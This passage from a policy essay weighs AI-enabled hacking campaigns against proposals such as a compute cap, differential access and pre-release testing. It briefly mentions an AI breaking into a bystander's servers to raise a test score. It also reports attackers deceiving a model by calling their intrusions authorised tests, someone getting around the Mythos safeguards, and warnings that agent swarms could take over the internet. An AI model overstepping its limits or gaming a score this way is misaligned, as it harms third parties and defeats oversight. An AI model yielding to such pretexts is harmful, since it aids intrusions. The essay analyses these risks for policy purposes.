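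That is a fair account of who was responsible, but it doesn't resolve MIRI's worry, which doesn't depend on malice. Scher and colleagues think an AI could cause human extinction as a side effect of pursuing some other goal. Breaking into a bystander's servers to raise a test score is a very small example of the same pattern. The GTG-1002 campaign doesn't fit that pattern, because people chose its targets and lied to the model about the purpose.

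### A lower cap, or one that covers existing models

The same facts could support the opposite conclusion. If an agreement is meant to keep dangerous hacking ability out of reach, but models it permits already have that ability, it should set a lower limit or control the use of finished models. This argument is also a reconstruction. MIRI's draft would let the technical body lower the thresholds, but nobody seems to have cited the hacking cases as a reason to do so.

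There is little reason to lower MIRI's cap today. The models in these cases whose training compute can be estimated all took more than 10^24 FLOP, so nobody could have trained them under the cap. A lower cap would mainly guard against more efficient training. Lowering the cap tenfold, to 10^23 FLOP, would delay a given ability by about 2.1 years if the compute it needs falls threefold a year, and by one year if it falls tenfold.

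The lower cap would also be harder to enforce. Sixteen H100s, which MIRI would leave unmonitored, need about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP but less than five months to reach 10^23. To keep the four-year margin, the agreement would have to monitor any cluster of two or more H100s.

Controlling finished models leads to much the same problem. Two or three H100s can hold DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so inspectors trying to stop people from running it privately would have to track chips almost one by one. Closed models are much easier to control, as the American government showed in June 2026.

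On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the reported reason was that someone had found a way around the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Two weeks later the department exempted some trusted partners, and on 1 July international users got the more widely used model back with tighter safeguards.

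A government can therefore remove a closed model from use within days, but this order was poorly suited to the hacking seen so far. The attackers in Anthropic's September report had used weaker Claude models, which the order did not cover. The government may have been trying to prevent attacks that had not yet happened, but the order also cut off businesses and government users in allied countries, some of whom could have used the models for defence. According to TechCentral.ie, LeCun compared the order to banning the printing press and predicted that it would have little effect.

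Woodward and Rogoyski cite the US restrictions on exporting strong encryption in the 1990s as a warning. Encryption methods spread anyway through academic papers and free software, and the government had largely given up by 2000. Open-weight models are just as easy to copy once published. But training a leading model takes thousands of chips, whereas a programmer can write an encryption program from a textbook. A government may therefore still be able to prevent the release of new open-weight models, even though it can't recall those already published.

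### Preventing worse attacks

A cap on AI capability can't undo the present harm from hacking, so the case for one on these grounds depends on the premises that later models will be much more dangerous in attackers' hands and that a cap would prevent or delay them. If both premises are true, a cap is worth having.

The evidence for the first premise is strong. *When AI Runs the Operations*, written by IAPS researchers for Just Security, describes the GTG-1002 campaign as an early experiment. It reports that the best models scored close to zero on Irregular's expert-level hacking challenges until mid-2025 and reached 60 per cent by late autumn. A year later, OpenAI's Astra models were taking over AISI's hardest test network. The second premise is less certain because much of the recent gain seems to have come from post-training, which a compute cap only partly restricts, and scaffolding, which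 it doesn't restrict at all.

If a cap took effect now and existing models stayed in service, GPT-6.2 Astra would remain available. The cap could still stop companies from training anything better and stop others from training an equally good open-weight model. If open-weight models stay three to ten months behind, one with GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability will appear by July 2027, and anyone could then run it without OpenAI's safeguards or monitoring. Preventing this is probably the most useful thing a cap could do about hacking in the near term. But the cap would have to take effect before a developer finished training such a model, because a rule that covered only training would not stop a company from publishing a model it had already trained.

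Leaders of AI companies made related arguments in 2026, although most wanted slower progress rather than a fixed ceiling, and hacking was not always their reason. Anthropic called in June for a coordinated pause or slowdown, citing concern about AI that improves itself without human oversight, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). That month, Amodei compared governments to a tree-creature in *The Lord of the Rings* that takes a day to say hello, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Kanchwala, in *'Biological Risks May Soon Follow'*, reports that Amodei cited Mythos Preview as evidence of the cyber risk and called for binding regulation and mandatory testing.

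After the Hugging Face break-in, people in the AI industry explicitly linked hacking to the pace of AI development. Sam Altman said the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, and later suggested slowing AI development to allow "enough time for society to harden". A week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, AI company employees published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives were among the signatories. The signatories wanted the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow down, partly to gain time for security measures. They were not asking anyone to slow down yet, as thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

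Amodei did ask for that in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he lists cyberattacks among the risks of AI and writes that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Give Safety Measures* (2026) reports a more dramatic warning, that within six to twelve months AI could lead a swarm of agents capable of taking over the entire internet.

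No published test comes close to showing that. AISI's hardest range is one small company network where nobody responds to alerts, while the internet is made up of a huge number of networks with different software and owners. But the institute was surprised by how soon AI beat that range, so forecasters shouldn't assume that the next obstacle will last.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposed principles for legislation, including outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. The wait would slow AI research, but it wouldn't necessarily give defenders early access to the new model. OpenAI's plan for limits based on perplexity, which came later that month, is closer to a cap.

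All of these proposals depend on defenders using the extra time. Michael Coates, the cybersecurity investor, gave the House committee discouraging figures from Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches. Organisations completely fixed only about 54 per cent of the flaws in devices at the edge of their networks, and took a median of 32 days to do it. Attackers can begin mass exploitation of flaws on the American government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities in a median of five days. A slowdown would help organisations that are already replacing old systems much more than those that would leave known flaws unfixed anyway.

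Governments may also want the abilities that a cap would deny them. The Just Security article quotes an American strategy from March 2026 that promises to adopt AI agents for network defence "and disruption". The article argues that a blanket ban on highly autonomous hacking agents is unlikely to succeed because states have strong reasons to build them. It proposes narrower commitments, such as never using these agents against nuclear command systems. The argument is weaker against a compute cap, because inspectors can monitor large training runs much more easily than secret hacking tools. But the United States and China would still have an incentive to reject a cap, since both would have to give up better tools for spying on each other.

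### Safeguards and defence

Anthropic drew a different conclusion from the campaign. In its November report, it argued that it should keep developing and releasing models while improving its safeguards, even though people can misuse the models on this scale, because the abilities that help attackers also make Claude crucial for defence. This argument depends on the assumptions that sophisticated attacks will happen anyway, that defenders can use the same models to stop them, and that safeguards will hinder attackers more than defenders.

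One company can reasonably assume that attacks will happen whether or not it sells its model. If Anthropic had stopped selling Claude, the group could probably have used a competitor's coding agent. But a cap would bind every developer, so attackers would be limited to the models that already existed. Anthropic's argument is therefore a good reason not to withdraw alone, but a much weaker reason to oppose a common limit.

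Defenders clearly benefit from AI. Anthropic used Claude to analyse the data from its own investigation. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, in July 2025. Only attackers had known about the flaw, and SQLite's maker fixed it before the attackers could exploit it. Woodward and Rogoyski also cite an IBM study in which organisations that used AI and automation extensively in security saved an average of more than two million dollars per breach. That comparison may overstate AI's benefit, since companies that can afford it probably have better security teams as well.

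Smaller organisations get less of this benefit. Hospitals and schools face better-equipped attackers but often lack the staff to use AI defences. Well-meant help can even add to the workload. An article in Just Security gives the example of cURL, a free program for transferring data, whose maintainers stopped offering rewards for reported flaws after people flooded them with poor AI-generated reports.

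Even if defenders need the best models, that doesn't mean everyone should have them. Four days after the GTG-1002 announcement, IAPS made a more limited proposal called differential access. Developers would give their most capable systems first to software makers, security firms and operators of critical infrastructure. Anthropic did something similar with Mythos, which it released only to approved American institutions. This approach gives defenders a head start, but only until attackers get a comparable model, possibly an open-weight one.

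IAPS also wants better basic security, because the 2025 campaign exploited existing gaps. In August 2026 Woodward and Rogoyski still thought AI did not give attackers access to systems with sound basic security. The Astra models' success on Zero Energy makes their view less reassuring, even though flaws in the test's set-up helped the models.

Better defence and a cap are compatible. A cap would stop both attackers' and defenders' models from improving while organisations fixed old systems. Organisations that fix flaws slowly would probably gain most from the delay. A company like Google, which can quickly use a better model on its own code, might be worse off.

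### What open-weight models change

Safeguards and monitoring work only while attackers have to go through the developer to use the model. Anthropic was slow to notice the GTG-1002 group, but it could see the group's requests, cut off its access to Claude by closing its accounts, warn the targets and improve its filters afterwards. The maker of an open-weight model can do none of this for copies running on other people's machines. Amodei makes this argument, while supporters of open models, according to Axios, consider it a strength that no single company can control who uses them.

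Graham told Congress it was "an enormous strategic advantage" that the Chinese group had to use American systems, because Anthropic could then detect the group. He warned that if China caught up, "we simply won't see the attacks coming". The advantage has since shrunk considerably. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) cites a finding by the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 that Chinese state-linked groups more than doubled their attacks after handing reconnaissance and malware development to DeepSeek and other open models. Lee adds that the companies behind Chinese models do not report criminal misuse.

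Lee reports that Dream, an Israeli firm, investigated an attack on Taiwan's government but could not tell which AI model the attackers had used. Over four days in July 2026, up to eight AI agents mapped 21 government systems, broke into at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The attackers described the job as an authorised security test, much as GTG-1002 had. If the model was closed, its developer had a chance to detect the attackers, but no developer has publicly reported doing so.

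Attackers with private models still need infrastructure that governments can seize. In August the US Justice Department seized the internet domains behind a scanning platform and a relay network used by a Chinese contractor group. Such seizures work whichever model the attackers run, but they come after the break-ins.

Restricting open-weight models would also hurt defenders. When Anthropic switched off its two models in June, organisations that ran an open-weight model on their own machines could still use it. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend such models to smaller countries as insurance for this reason. Simon Willison quotes Anthropic as saying that it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and as calling for a crackdown on large-scale distillation.

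Testing before release is a compromise between a ban and no rule. A government can test a closed model both before and after release, and the developer can respond to the results, but only testing before release can prevent harm from an open-weight model. A government that wants to allow open-weight models therefore has good reason to demand more evidence of safety before their release, even when they are weaker than the best closed models. Such a rule would not need a compute cap, but it would need China's agreement, since many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

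### Whether the evidence is strong enough

LeCun's complaint about questionable studies and Dan Tentler's refusal to believe the account both suggest that governments should not act on this evidence. Neither has set out the full argument, which might be that the campaign should not influence policy because the evidence is too weak: outsiders can't check Anthropic's description of the campaign, the company has an interest in the rules that follow, and nobody has measured how much AI added to what the attackers could do without it.

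The doubts about this one campaign are justified, but they are no longer much reason to doubt AI's hacking ability, because AISI's tests and the records that Hunt.io and Unit 42 found on attackers' servers don't depend on Anthropic's account. The evidence is still poor on how common AI-run intrusions are and how much damage they add. Governments could get better evidence by requiring developers to report serious misuse and victims to report how attackers got in.

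How much evidence a policy needs also depends on what it costs. A measure is worth taking if

p × H > C,

where p is the chance that it prevents the harm, H is the size of the harm and C is the cost of the measure. If the harm would cost twenty times as much as the measure, a 5 per cent chance of preventing it is enough. Sharing threat information and testing models cost little compared with a major breach, so even a sceptic could support them.

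MIRI's cap has far greater drawbacks. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, risk leaks of sensitive information and impose costs on industry and financial markets. Espionage against a few dozen organisations could not justify those drawbacks. They justify the cap by the risk of human extinction, which they note many experts put at around 10 per cent. The hacking cases give readers who reject that estimate little other reason to support the cap.

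Waiting for better evidence is also risky, especially for open-weight models. A developer that finds its closed model more dangerous than expected can restrict it the same day, but attackers may already have a copy of an open-weight model by the time anyone discovers that it is more dangerous than expected.
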